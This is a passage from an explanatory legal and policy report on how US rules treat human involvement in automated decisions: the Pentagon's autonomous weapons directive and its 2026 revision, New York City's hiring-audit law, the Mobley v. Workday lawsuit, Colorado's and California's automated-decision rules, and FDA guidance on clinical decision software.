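It is also unclear what an operator must select. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a type of tank. In a Just Security example, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is hard to say whether the commander or the software selected those targets.

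The directive also sets no minimum time for the operator's choice. It requires screens that help operators make informed decisions, and training in the system's limits. But software may find, rank and present targets, and the weapon remains semi-autonomous as long as the operator keeps control of the choice. An officer who approves 80 suggested targets in an hour has an average of 45 seconds for each. Under the GDPR, a loan clerk who approved automated recommendations at that pace would raise doubts about whether a person was really making the decisions.

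#### Criticism of the directive

US policy does not require a human in the loop for weapons, though some commentators assume it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explained this before the Defense Department revised its directive in 2023. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons either. Its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation.

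Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the reviews to be transparent and the waivers limited, and points out that the directive doesn't apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. It also calls for a national law and a treaty. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told reporters that the department could not discuss the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The department had disclosed little more by June 2026.

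Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) were more favourable. They thought the 2023 edition had turned an unclear review into a procedure officials could follow, with a flow chart and an advisory working group, and had added no major new limits. Their view supports the directive as a way of managing development, but it doesn't address the critics' complaint that nobody outside the department can tell how strictly officials apply it.

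In 2026, CSIS raised a different objection in *Defining Autonomy*, arguing that the department should treat the software that links finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system itself. If software picks 80 buildings and a missile then flies to coordinates that an officer approved, the directive classifies the missile, even though it is the least autonomous part of the process.

#### The revision of 2026

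On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. He did so in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which is mainly about adopting AI faster. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public policy.

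Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona questioned the timetable. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting US troops, and warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems. He set a deadline of 26 June for answers. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted that the memorandum reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements.

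The department had by then quarrelled with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a new policy under which suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it in February and March. Because the directive permits autonomous weapons that pass review, Anthropic's contract terms were stricter about human control than the government's policy. NSPM-11 now requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify one without the government's approval.

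Some legislators want to put the definition in a statute, which a president could not rewrite by memorandum. The *HALO Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would define an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention, whereas the directive uses "select and engage". On its own, the bill's "or" would cover a homing missile that a pilot aims at a particular aircraft, because the missile engages its target without further help. Under the directive, that missile is semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target.

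## Hiring software in New York City and the Workday lawsuit

Federal instructions to agencies don't bind private employers, but city and state laws can. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results and notified candidates who live in the city. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

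Whether New York City's law covers a hiring tool depends partly on how much of the decision people make. The statute, as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, covers a tool that issues a score, classification or recommendation if an employer uses it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". If recruiters make enough of the decision themselves, the employer has none of the law's duties.

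### The bias audit and the notices

The auditor compares how the software treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of these. For software that selects people, the auditor works out the share of each group that it selects. For software that scores people, the auditor works out the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Then

- impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group that does best

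The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the example of an employer that scores applicants for "culture fit". In the example, 64.2% of Hispanic applicants and 37.5% of white applicants score above the median, so the impact ratio for white applicants is 0.58.

New York City sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a low one and keep using the tool. But the calculation follows federal guidelines on employee selection, which generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Publishing a low ratio could therefore help a rejected applicant sue, which gives employers a reason to keep their tools outside the law's scope. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability.

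*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of AI auditing, points out that the rules let auditors decide how they get access to the software, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it.

Employers must notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool, but a line on their careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process if there is one. Employers don't have to offer an alternative, so applicants who learn that software will score their applications gain no right to have a person read them instead.

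### When a score "substantially assists" a decision

The department, which enforces the law, defined the statute's key phrase in its 2023 rules. An employer uses a tool to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions if it

1. relies solely on the tool's output, with no other factors considered,
2. uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other, or
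3. uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decision-making.

Earlier versions of the law and its rules were broader. The bill as introduced in 2020 covered software that automatically filtered candidates to establish a preferred one, regardless of how much weight the employer gave the result. The department's first draft of the rules, in September 2022, would have covered output that modified a person's conclusion as well as output that overruled it. The second draft, that December, removed the reference to modifying a conclusion. The department said it had changed the definition "to ensure greater focus" after hearing from employers, employment agencies, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups, but it did not identify who had asked for the change.

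*Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the department's page for the rule, lists comments on the second draft from the New York Civil Liberties Union, the Society for Human Resource Management, the law firm Gibson Dunn and Workday, a large supplier of hiring software. In its comment, NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, asked the department to consider exempting health care. NYU Langone had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year, and said it could not process them effectively without data analytics.

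The final rules also widened the range of techniques that the definition covers. According to Proskauer, a law firm, the department deleted a requirement that developers refine the software through cross-validation or with training and testing data. Software now qualifies if a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their weights. Hiring software built with logistic regression therefore qualifies, but a hand-written rule that rejects applicants without a driving licence does not. Whether the EU definition covers software built with logistic regression is in dispute.

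#### Equal weights

An employer can avoid the law's requirements by giving the score the same weight as another criterion. Suppose a firm ranks applicants by a software score, a mark for experience and a test mark. The firm needs an audit if the score counts for 34% of the total and the others for 33% each, but not if each counts for a third. The federal "principal basis" test for government agencies is harder to avoid this way.

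Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. Suppose one applicant gets 90 from the software and 70 on each of the other two measures, while a second gets 40 from the software and 72 on each of the others. The averages are about 77 and 61, so the first applicant ranks higher entirely because of the software. When most applicants have similar experience and test marks, the software's score can decide the ranking even if its official weight is small.

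Many recruiters use no formula. They form an impression from the score, the CV and a covering letter, and nobody can say with confidence which weighed most. The employer alone decides which did. Unlike a provider that uses the filter in the EU's AI Act, it doesn't have to record its reasons or register the tool.

### Few audits and little enforcement

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were following the law. They had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the published audits and notices that an applicant should be able to find. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

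That is fewer than one employer in 20, but the rest were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer without a published audit may use no such software. It may use some but have concluded that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters' judgement outweighs the score, or it may be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, and the study's title is its name for this problem. Nearly all the audits that the students did find reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had more reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

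The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a report published in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's summary, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department, and the department found one problem in its review of 32 companies, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

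Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. They also explain that the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified employers with published audits. The review therefore tested how well companies followed the law once they had accepted that it covered them, and could not show whether other companies had wrongly decided that they were exempt.

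The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another, promising better handling of complaints, closer review of audits and more use of interviews and software demonstrations. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The main gap in enforcement remains, because rejected applicants rarely know how much weight the employer gave a score and so have little basis for a complaint.

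### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in federal court in California in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. He and the applicants who have joined him argue that Workday's AI disadvantages people because of race, sex, age or disability. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections arrived within hours, which the applicants regard as a sign that nobody had read their applications.

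Workday denies this and says its customers make the decisions. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a CV with those in a job advertisement and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Customers can switch it off or ignore it. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, used much the same defence.

#### The vendor as the employer's agent

US discrimination statutes apply to employers, employment agencies and employers' agents, so the applicants had to argue that Workday, a software company, belonged to one of these categories. Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that it was an employment agency, but in July 2024 she allowed the case to proceed on the theory that it was an agent, because its customers had allegedly handed over their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them" (quoted in Law and the Workplace, 2024).

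Before that ruling, Lin had asked both sides whether anyone would be liable if a vendor sold software that it knew would screen out every graduate of historically Black colleges. The law firm Epstein Becker Green took the question as a sign that the judge worried about leaving vendors outside the law. In that case, the employer might not know what the software did, and the vendor would not be the employer. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar gap in the SCHUFA case.

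The judge used a spreadsheet to illustrate a limit of the agent theory. If an employer sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and refuses to interview the older ones, the spreadsheet software's maker is not liable, because the software only carried out the employer's instruction. Workday would be in the same position if its software only applied criteria that each employer had chosen. The EU similarly excludes software that follows rules written by people from its definition of AI, but the judge's distinction determines who is responsible, not whether the software is AI.

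#### The collective and the proposed classes

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective for the age claim, which let applicants aged 40 and over be notified of the case and choose to join it. Workday had argued that the group had no members because its software could not reject anyone without some participation by the employer. Lin answered in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that taking part in a decision covers more than rejecting people automatically. Someone with a "low" match could belong to the collective even if a recruiter made the final choice.

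She also held that the weight each employer gave the software's recommendations did not matter at this stage. Under Local Law 144, that weight decides whether an employer has any duties. The alleged injury in the lawsuit is having to compete on unequal terms, which an applicant can suffer even if the score was only one factor among several.

Workday has since lost several attempts to narrow the case. In March 2026 Lin confirmed that job applicants as well as employees can bring this kind of age claim (HR Dive, 2026). In June she let claims under California's employment discrimination statute go ahead. Workday had argued that its liability under that statute depended on its customers' liability, but Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the conduct.

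The judge must now decide whether the applicants can sue as a group. In September they asked her to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday called itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge" and said there was no evidence that its AI had scored most of the people in the collective. It also said applicants described the same rejections or silence from nearly 500 employers that had not switched on a disputed feature as from the 112 that had.

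That last comparison is weak because most applications fail everywhere, so individual accounts of rejection are little evidence of whether older people fared worse where the software was on. Only comparing success rates by age could settle that, and Workday points out that the data the applicants obtained contains no ages. In 2025 the judge suggested using facts such as graduation year as a substitute for age. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

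### Why discrimination law needs no definition of AI

The applicants rely on disparate impact, the rule that a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended that. They must show a significant disparity and prove that a specific practice caused it. The practice can be a written exam, a height requirement or a piece of software. Lin therefore didn't have to decide in her orders whether Candidate Skills Match is an AI system, and an employer can't avoid the rule by switching to an older statistical method or adding a reviewer. California's employment rules define automated-decision systems but apply existing discrimination law to them.

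Human involvement still matters as evidence, because a score that recruiters ignored cannot have caused the disparity. But if recruiters followed the score, their approval doesn't excuse the employer.

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the federal agencies that enforce civil rights law to stop using the disparate impact theory. The order doesn't prevent private suits such as Mobley's, but applicants now have to find and pay for much of the evidence themselves, or find lawyers who will.

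### The hiring process in New York

If the firm in the recruitment example were hiring in New York City, version A would fall under Local Law 144. The firm rejects 900 applicants solely because of their scores. The department gives an example in which software that only screens applications at an early stage needs an audit, even if people make the final choice.

The firm might escape the law without adding any human review. It could average the score with a mark for years of experience and another for qualifications, give all three equal weight and reject the bottom 900 automatically. Under the wording of the rules, the score would then be neither the only factor nor the one with the most weight. The department could reply that the average is itself the tool's output, which would mean the firm was relying on that output alone, and the rules don't settle whether this is right.

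The law probably doesn't cover Version B, because the recruiter grades all 1,000 applications before seeing the scores, and the firm can give the grade at least as much weight as the score. If the recruiter regularly changed a grade of "invite" to "reject" because of a low score, the third part of the definition would apply.

Discrimination law covers both versions. Suppose 400 of the applicants are over 40 and 600 are younger, and in version A the software puts 20 older and 80 younger applicants in the top 100. The software alone produced this disparity, with selection rates of 5% and 13.3% and an impact ratio of about 0.38.

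Suppose the recruiter in version B invites 12 older and 28 younger applicants, a ratio of about 0.64. If the grades recorded beforehand would have led to 15 and 25 invitations, a ratio of 0.9, most of the gap appeared after the recruiter saw the scores. The firm's records would then help the applicants prove their case. If the grades would have produced the same 12 and 28, the records would show that the software didn't cause the gap, and the firm would have to defend its recruiter's judgement.

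## Colorado and California: two tests for the human part in a decision

On 1 January 2027, rules on software that helps make decisions about people start to apply in Colorado and California. Both states call this software automated decision-making technology (ADMT). Colorado will regulate software that influences a decision, even if a person makes the decision, while California's privacy agency will regulate software only if it replaces human decision-making. A second California agency already has employment rules that cover any software that helps an employer decide.

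### Colorado's 2024 act and its repeal

Colorado passed its first AI act, SB 24-205, in 2024. The act covered AI systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, "consequential" decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and was capable of altering the result. Careful human review would rarely have taken software outside this test, because a score that didn't alter the result might still have been capable of altering it.

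The act would have required companies that used such systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination caused by the software, assess its impact and run a risk management programme. These duties never took effect because the legislature postponed the act and then replaced it.

According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), President Trump had criticised the act as "excessive State regulation" in a December 2025 executive order, which directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needed Congress or a court to overturn the act. In April 2026 xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued in federal court, arguing that the act was unconstitutional. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

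Colorado replaced the act a few weeks later. The lawsuit can't be the whole explanation, because a state working group had already proposed new wording in March. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes the group's test, that software must "materially influence" a decision, as a higher bar than "substantial factor". Business and civil society groups were each split on the new bill, SB 26-189. At a Senate hearing on 5 May, the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association supported it, while the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and Consumer Reports wanted amendments, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May.

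Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the lawsuit against Colorado's original AI act was continuing after the act's repeal and that enforcement was suspended. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the suit could delay the new law. It is unclear how far a challenge to the old text can delay the new one.

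### Software that "materially influences" a decision

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, ADMT materially influences a consequential decision if two things are true:

1. its output is a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) that someone uses in making the decision, and
2. the output affects the outcome, for example because it ranks or scores people, recommends a result or limits the options.

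The second condition is the main change from 2024. The output must now have affected the result, whereas before it only had to be capable of altering it. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

The definition of ADMT itself covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. It doesn't mention learning or inference, so a hand-written rule that rejects applicants without a driving licence could qualify, although the same rule falls outside the EU's definition of an AI system.

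The legislature then removed several kinds of software from the definition:

- ordinary tools such as calculators, databases and spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning
- tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review
- chatbots that nobody markets or intends for consequential decisions, if their terms of use also forbid such use

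The second exclusion works much like the EU's exemption for preparatory tasks. A program that puts 1,000 CVs into one format is outside the act, but one that also gives each CV a star rating does more than organise information. The third exclusion is easily lost. It arguably no longer applies when a recruiter pastes 50 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best ten, because the recruiter intends to use the chatbot for a consequential decision.

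### Presuming influence

Companies wanted to know what counts as a "non-de minimis" factor, and the legislature let the attorney general answer this in rules. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) put forward two possible standards. Both would apply when software scores, ranks or classifies a person, or sets a threshold. The department would presume that the output materially influenced the decision if the decision was consistent with the output and the decision-maker either saw the output or saw information that the output had determined they would see. The company could rebut this presumption with evidence, but the two standards differed in what that evidence had to show.

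| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An output is a trivial factor if | its effect was only trifling, trivial or incidental | it was not a substantial factor, for example because independent information played a "significantly larger role" |
| Evidence that can rebut the presumption | The decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the output, never saw it, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off such as a minimum grade | A decision-maker with authority and knowledge of the subject independently reviewed substantial other information, and the decision fits that information |

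The department chose Standard 2 in a revised draft on 6 October, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. Under the draft, consistently applied cut-offs also count as rebuttal evidence.

Standard 2 is much easier for a company to meet. Most CVs contain something that supports an invitation and something that supports a rejection. A recruiter who sees a score of 35 before reading a CV may notice mainly its weaknesses, reject the applicant and sincerely report that the decision fits the CV. Under Standard 1, the company would need better evidence that the judgement didn't come from the score. Standard 2 is therefore worse at detecting automation bias.

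The Chamber supports Standard 2 but wants the department to drop the condition that the decision be consistent with the output. It argues that the condition "conflates correlation with causation" and penalises accurate software. The objection has some force. Suppose a recruiter and a program each judge nine applicants in ten correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of applicants even if neither influences the other. If the recruiter saw the scores, the presumption would apply to all 82%.

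But the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the company is the only party likely to have any. Without the presumption, an applicant would have to prove what went on in a recruiter's mind. New York City's law has no such presumption.

Other trade groups wanted human involvement to count for more in the test. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, complained that the act's definitions, as written, don't separate wholly automated processes from those in which a person takes part, and asked for a standard based on meaningful human involvement. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, wanted the rules to presume that general-purpose AI tools don't trigger the act when a person keeps full authority over the decision. That would have recreated the loophole that the attorney general's presumption closes, because a recruiter who approves every recommendation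 in nine seconds still has full authority. CCIA had a better case on forecasting software, because a program that predicts a warehouse needs 40 workers on a shift limits the manager's choices but doesn't evaluate anyone.

The US privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the rulemaking in July. By October, the three groups still considered the draft rules a step forward but found them too weak, warning that companies could use several provisions to evade responsibility (EPIC, 2026).

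The attorney general has to adopt rules by 1 January 2027. A public hearing took place on 26 October, but no final rules appear to have come out by early December. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* treats the act's start date as dependent on finished rules, but the bill's effective-date section contains no such condition. The attorney general's office has told companies that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapt. The Chamber objects that this promise isn't binding.

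### Human review after the decision

A Colorado company whose software materially influences decisions must tell people beforehand that it uses the software, and can do so with a prominent public notice. If a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what was decided and what part the software played. The person can then ask the company to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision.

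The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also require the company to describe what its human reviewers did. One example in the draft is a notice telling a rejected job applicant that the employer gave a software score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. The department thus assumes that an equally weighted score can require a notice in Colorado, though the same weighting can exempt an employer from New York City's law.

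The act defines "meaningful human review" in more detail than most laws. The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision, be trained, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the software's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind its output. Like the EU's rules on oversight, the definition doesn't mention time.

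This review doesn't exempt the company from the act. The company owes the review because the act already applies, and reconsidering a rejection later doesn't undo the software's influence on the original decision. Human involvement in the original decision can keep a company outside the act, but only if it reduces the software's influence.

Companies must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act doesn't define. A lender with 20 disputed loans would struggle to argue that reviewing them again is unreasonable, but an employer that used software because reading 50,000 applications would have cost too much has an obvious argument. The limit is therefore likely to matter most where people did least in the original decision. SIFMA asked the department to confirm that the phrase limits only human review and not requests for access or correction, which is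 also the natural reading of the text.

The Chamber argues that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override, and that the department's draft goes beyond it. But the statute also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not default to the software, and these two conditions exclude rubber-stamping most directly.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, a company that breaks it usually gets 60 days to fix the violation before any legal action, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly.

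### California's privacy rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) wrote its rules under the state's main privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act. They cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those on jobs, housing, credit, education and health care. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that software substantially replaces a person if the business uses its output to make the decision without "human involvement". To count as involved, a person must

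1. know how to interpret and use the output,
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information, and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

All three are necessary. A clerk who clears 400 alerts an hour fails the second, and an assistant who spots errors but must forward every case unchanged fails the third. The test excludes nominal reviewers more firmly than the word "replace" suggests. But it concerns what the reviewer knows and does and doesn't limit the software's influence, so a recruiter who studies every application and then follows the score 99 times in 100 could still count as involved.

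If software does replace human decision-making, the business must tell the people affected before using it and answer their questions about how it reached the result. It must also let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. A business that provides the appeal doesn't need to provide the opt-out, so human involvement can relieve a business of duties both when the decision is made and on appeal. The opt-out has other exceptions, including one for hiring software that only assesses ability to do the job and doesn't discriminate unlawfully.

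California's rules also cover fewer organisations than Colorado's. They apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's act has no size threshold and includes non-profits.

#### The version that covered assistance

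The CPPA's first formal proposal, in November 2024, was much broader because it also covered software that "substantially facilitated" human decision-making, meaning that a person used its output as a key factor. A score that a recruiter treated as the main reason for a rejection would have qualified, even if the recruiter read the application carefully. This standard resembles the "principal basis" test for US federal agencies.

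Businesses objected to the cost and breadth of the proposal. Some state legislators argued that the agency was going beyond the powers voters had given it, and Governor Gavin Newsom warned the agency in April 2025 about unintended consequences and the burden on the technology industry. Some of the agency's board members had similar doubts. The board removed "substantially facilitate" that spring and finished the rules in September. Agency staff estimated that the changes would cut the first-year cost of the ADMT rules from $834 million to $143 million, largely because far fewer businesses would have to comply.

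The best argument for the cut is that the rights in these rules suit decisions that software makes alone, where it is clear what opting out means. When a recruiter reads an application alongside a score, the applicant already has the human attention that an opt-out would provide, and an opt-out would force the business to run a second process just to hide the score.

Privacy groups and unions opposed the narrowing because a score can determine the result even when a person formally makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned the same way in the SCHUFA case. The narrowing also makes violations harder to detect. A business that concludes its reviewers are involved does not have to give applicants an ADMT notice, so nothing prompts applicants to question that conclusion.

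CCIA says Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's. That was clearly true of Standard 1, but Standard 2 narrows the gap. A Colorado company can rebut the presumption by showing that a knowledgeable person with authority independently reviewed other substantial information. This is close to California's three conditions. The main remaining differences are that the decision must fit the other information, that this information should outweigh the score, and that a Colorado company starts with the burden of proof.

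### California's employment rules

California's Civil Rights Council, which writes regulations under the state's employment discrimination law, took the opposite approach. Its rules, in force since 1 October 2025, define an automated-decision system as a computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or "facilitates human decision making" about one. This definition covers a program that ranks CVs, even if a recruiter reads every CV. It also covers software that analyses interview videos or directs job advertisements to particular groups.

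California ended up with both tests because the two agencies have different jobs. A 2020 ballot measure instructed the privacy agency to create rights of access and opt-out for automated decision-making but didn't define the term. The agency's definition therefore decides which businesses take on new duties and the costs that come with them. The Civil Rights Council was explaining a prohibition on discrimination that already applied to every decision an employer makes, with or without software. A broad definition adds little to an employer's liability, whereas a narrow one might have suggested that employers could discriminate through software as long as a person signed the rejection.

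The employment rules do add one substantial duty: employers must keep the software's data and related personnel records for four years. Employers complained that this was burdensome and that "facilitates" could include almost any office program. The Council did exclude ordinary tools such as word processors and spreadsheets, as long as they don't make employment decisions. For workers, the weakness is that employers don't have to tell applicants about the software, so the records help only someone who already suspects discrimination.

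### The hiring process under the three tests

Suppose the firm in the recruitment example hires in both states and is large enough for California's privacy rules to apply. In version A, the software alone rejects 900 of the 1,000 applicants.

In Colorado, the analysis for the 900 has four steps.

1. The software computes scores from personal data, so it is ADMT.
2. Selecting people for a job is a consequential decision.
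3. The cut-off determined which applications the recruiter saw, and the rejections are consistent with it. The department would presume material influence, and the firm has no independent review with which to rebut the presumption.
4. The firm must send each of the 900 an explanation within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

If all 900 asked for a review, the recruiter would need 75 hours at five minutes each. That is less time than version B routinely takes, which would weaken the firm's case if it argued that this much review was unreasonable.

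The 60 people whom the recruiter rejected from the shortlist are harder to classify. The software ranked them among the best, so rejecting them looks inconsistent with its output, and the presumption would not apply. But someone ranked 97th out of 100 could argue that a low place on the shortlist is consistent with rejection. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that the presumption applies when a recruiter looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. That describes most of the 40 invitations if the recruiter worked down the list, but the people invited have no adverse outcome to challenge.

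Under California's privacy rules, the software replaces a human for the 900, because nobody reviews anything about them. The firm must give them the notice and the explanation, but it may not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if the software assesses only their ability to do the job and doesn't discriminate unlawfully. A recruiter with authority looked at the applications of the 60. If the recruiter also knew how to interpret the scores, those rejections fall outside the rules, though one minute is little time for analysis.

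Version B, in which the recruiter grades every application before seeing its score, meets California's three conditions if the recruiter understands the scores. It would also rebut Colorado's presumption under either standard, because the first example of rebuttal evidence under Standard 1 was a judgement recorded before the output became available.

However, Colorado's test applies to each decision separately, so a good process doesn't determine the result in every case. If the score changed three of the 40 invitations, as in the federal example, three applicants lost their places because of it. For them, the software affected the outcome, and its influence was not trivial. The firm could identify them from its own records.

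In a third version, the recruiter reads all 1,000 applications with the score already on the screen and agrees with it 950 times. In California the software would probably fall outside the privacy rules, because the recruiter analysed the applications and could have decided otherwise. In Colorado each rejection that matched the score would create a presumption against the firm, which would have to show what else the recruiter considered in that case. Notes on every application would probably be enough under Standard 2, but a log showing only that the recruiter agreed with the score 950 times would not.

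In all three versions, the software at least facilitates the recruiter's choice, so the Civil Rights Council's definition covers it. The firm has to keep the scores for four years even in version B, and a rejected applicant who sues for discrimination could use them to compare how the software and the recruiter treated different groups.

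## Health care: software a clinician can check, and insurers' claim denials

In US health care, a clinician's review can remove a legal duty or fulfil one. A company selling software that advises doctors can avoid regulation as a maker of medical devices if the doctors can check the advice for themselves. A health insurer that uses software when it refuses to pay for treatment must generally have a clinician make the decision. Patients are suing two large insurers over whether their doctors make these decisions or only sign them.

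### Advice to doctors that is not a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include software for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Many devices need the FDA's clearance or approval before they go on sale. In 2016 Congress took some software out of the definition of a device by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

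1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a device that tests samples such as blood, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. Its maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its maker intends it to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
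4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for those recommendations independently, and not to rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance on how the agency interprets these criteria. Under the first criterion, a program that marks a shadow on a scan is a device because it analyses an image, no matter how carefully a radiologist checks the result. The FDA also considers how often a measurement is taken. It regards a single blood glucose result as medical information but a continuous glucose monitor's readings as a pattern, so software that analyses those readings is a device.

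The exemption covers only advice to professionals. Software that gives the same advice to patients or their carers is a device. Congress also excluded the highest-risk class of devices from the exemption, and it allowed the health secretary to bring a software function back under regulation if it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What the doctor must be able to review

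The fourth criterion is the one that depends on the human reviewer. The FDA recommends that makers meet it by giving the doctor

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the information it needs about the patient, and how to obtain that information
- a plain-language account of how the maker developed and tested it, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
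- relevant facts about the particular patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

A maker may use another approach if it has the same effect. But in the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions cannot meet the criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. An alarm that detects signs of sepsis in a patient's record is therefore a device, even if it fully displays its reasoning. Unlike the EU's and Colorado's rules on human review, this test takes account of the time available.

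The criterion concerns what the maker intends doctors to be able to do. If a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading the explanation, that alone does not make the software a device. The maker judges for itself whether its product qualifies and does not have to enter an exempt product in a public register.

### One product on each side of the line

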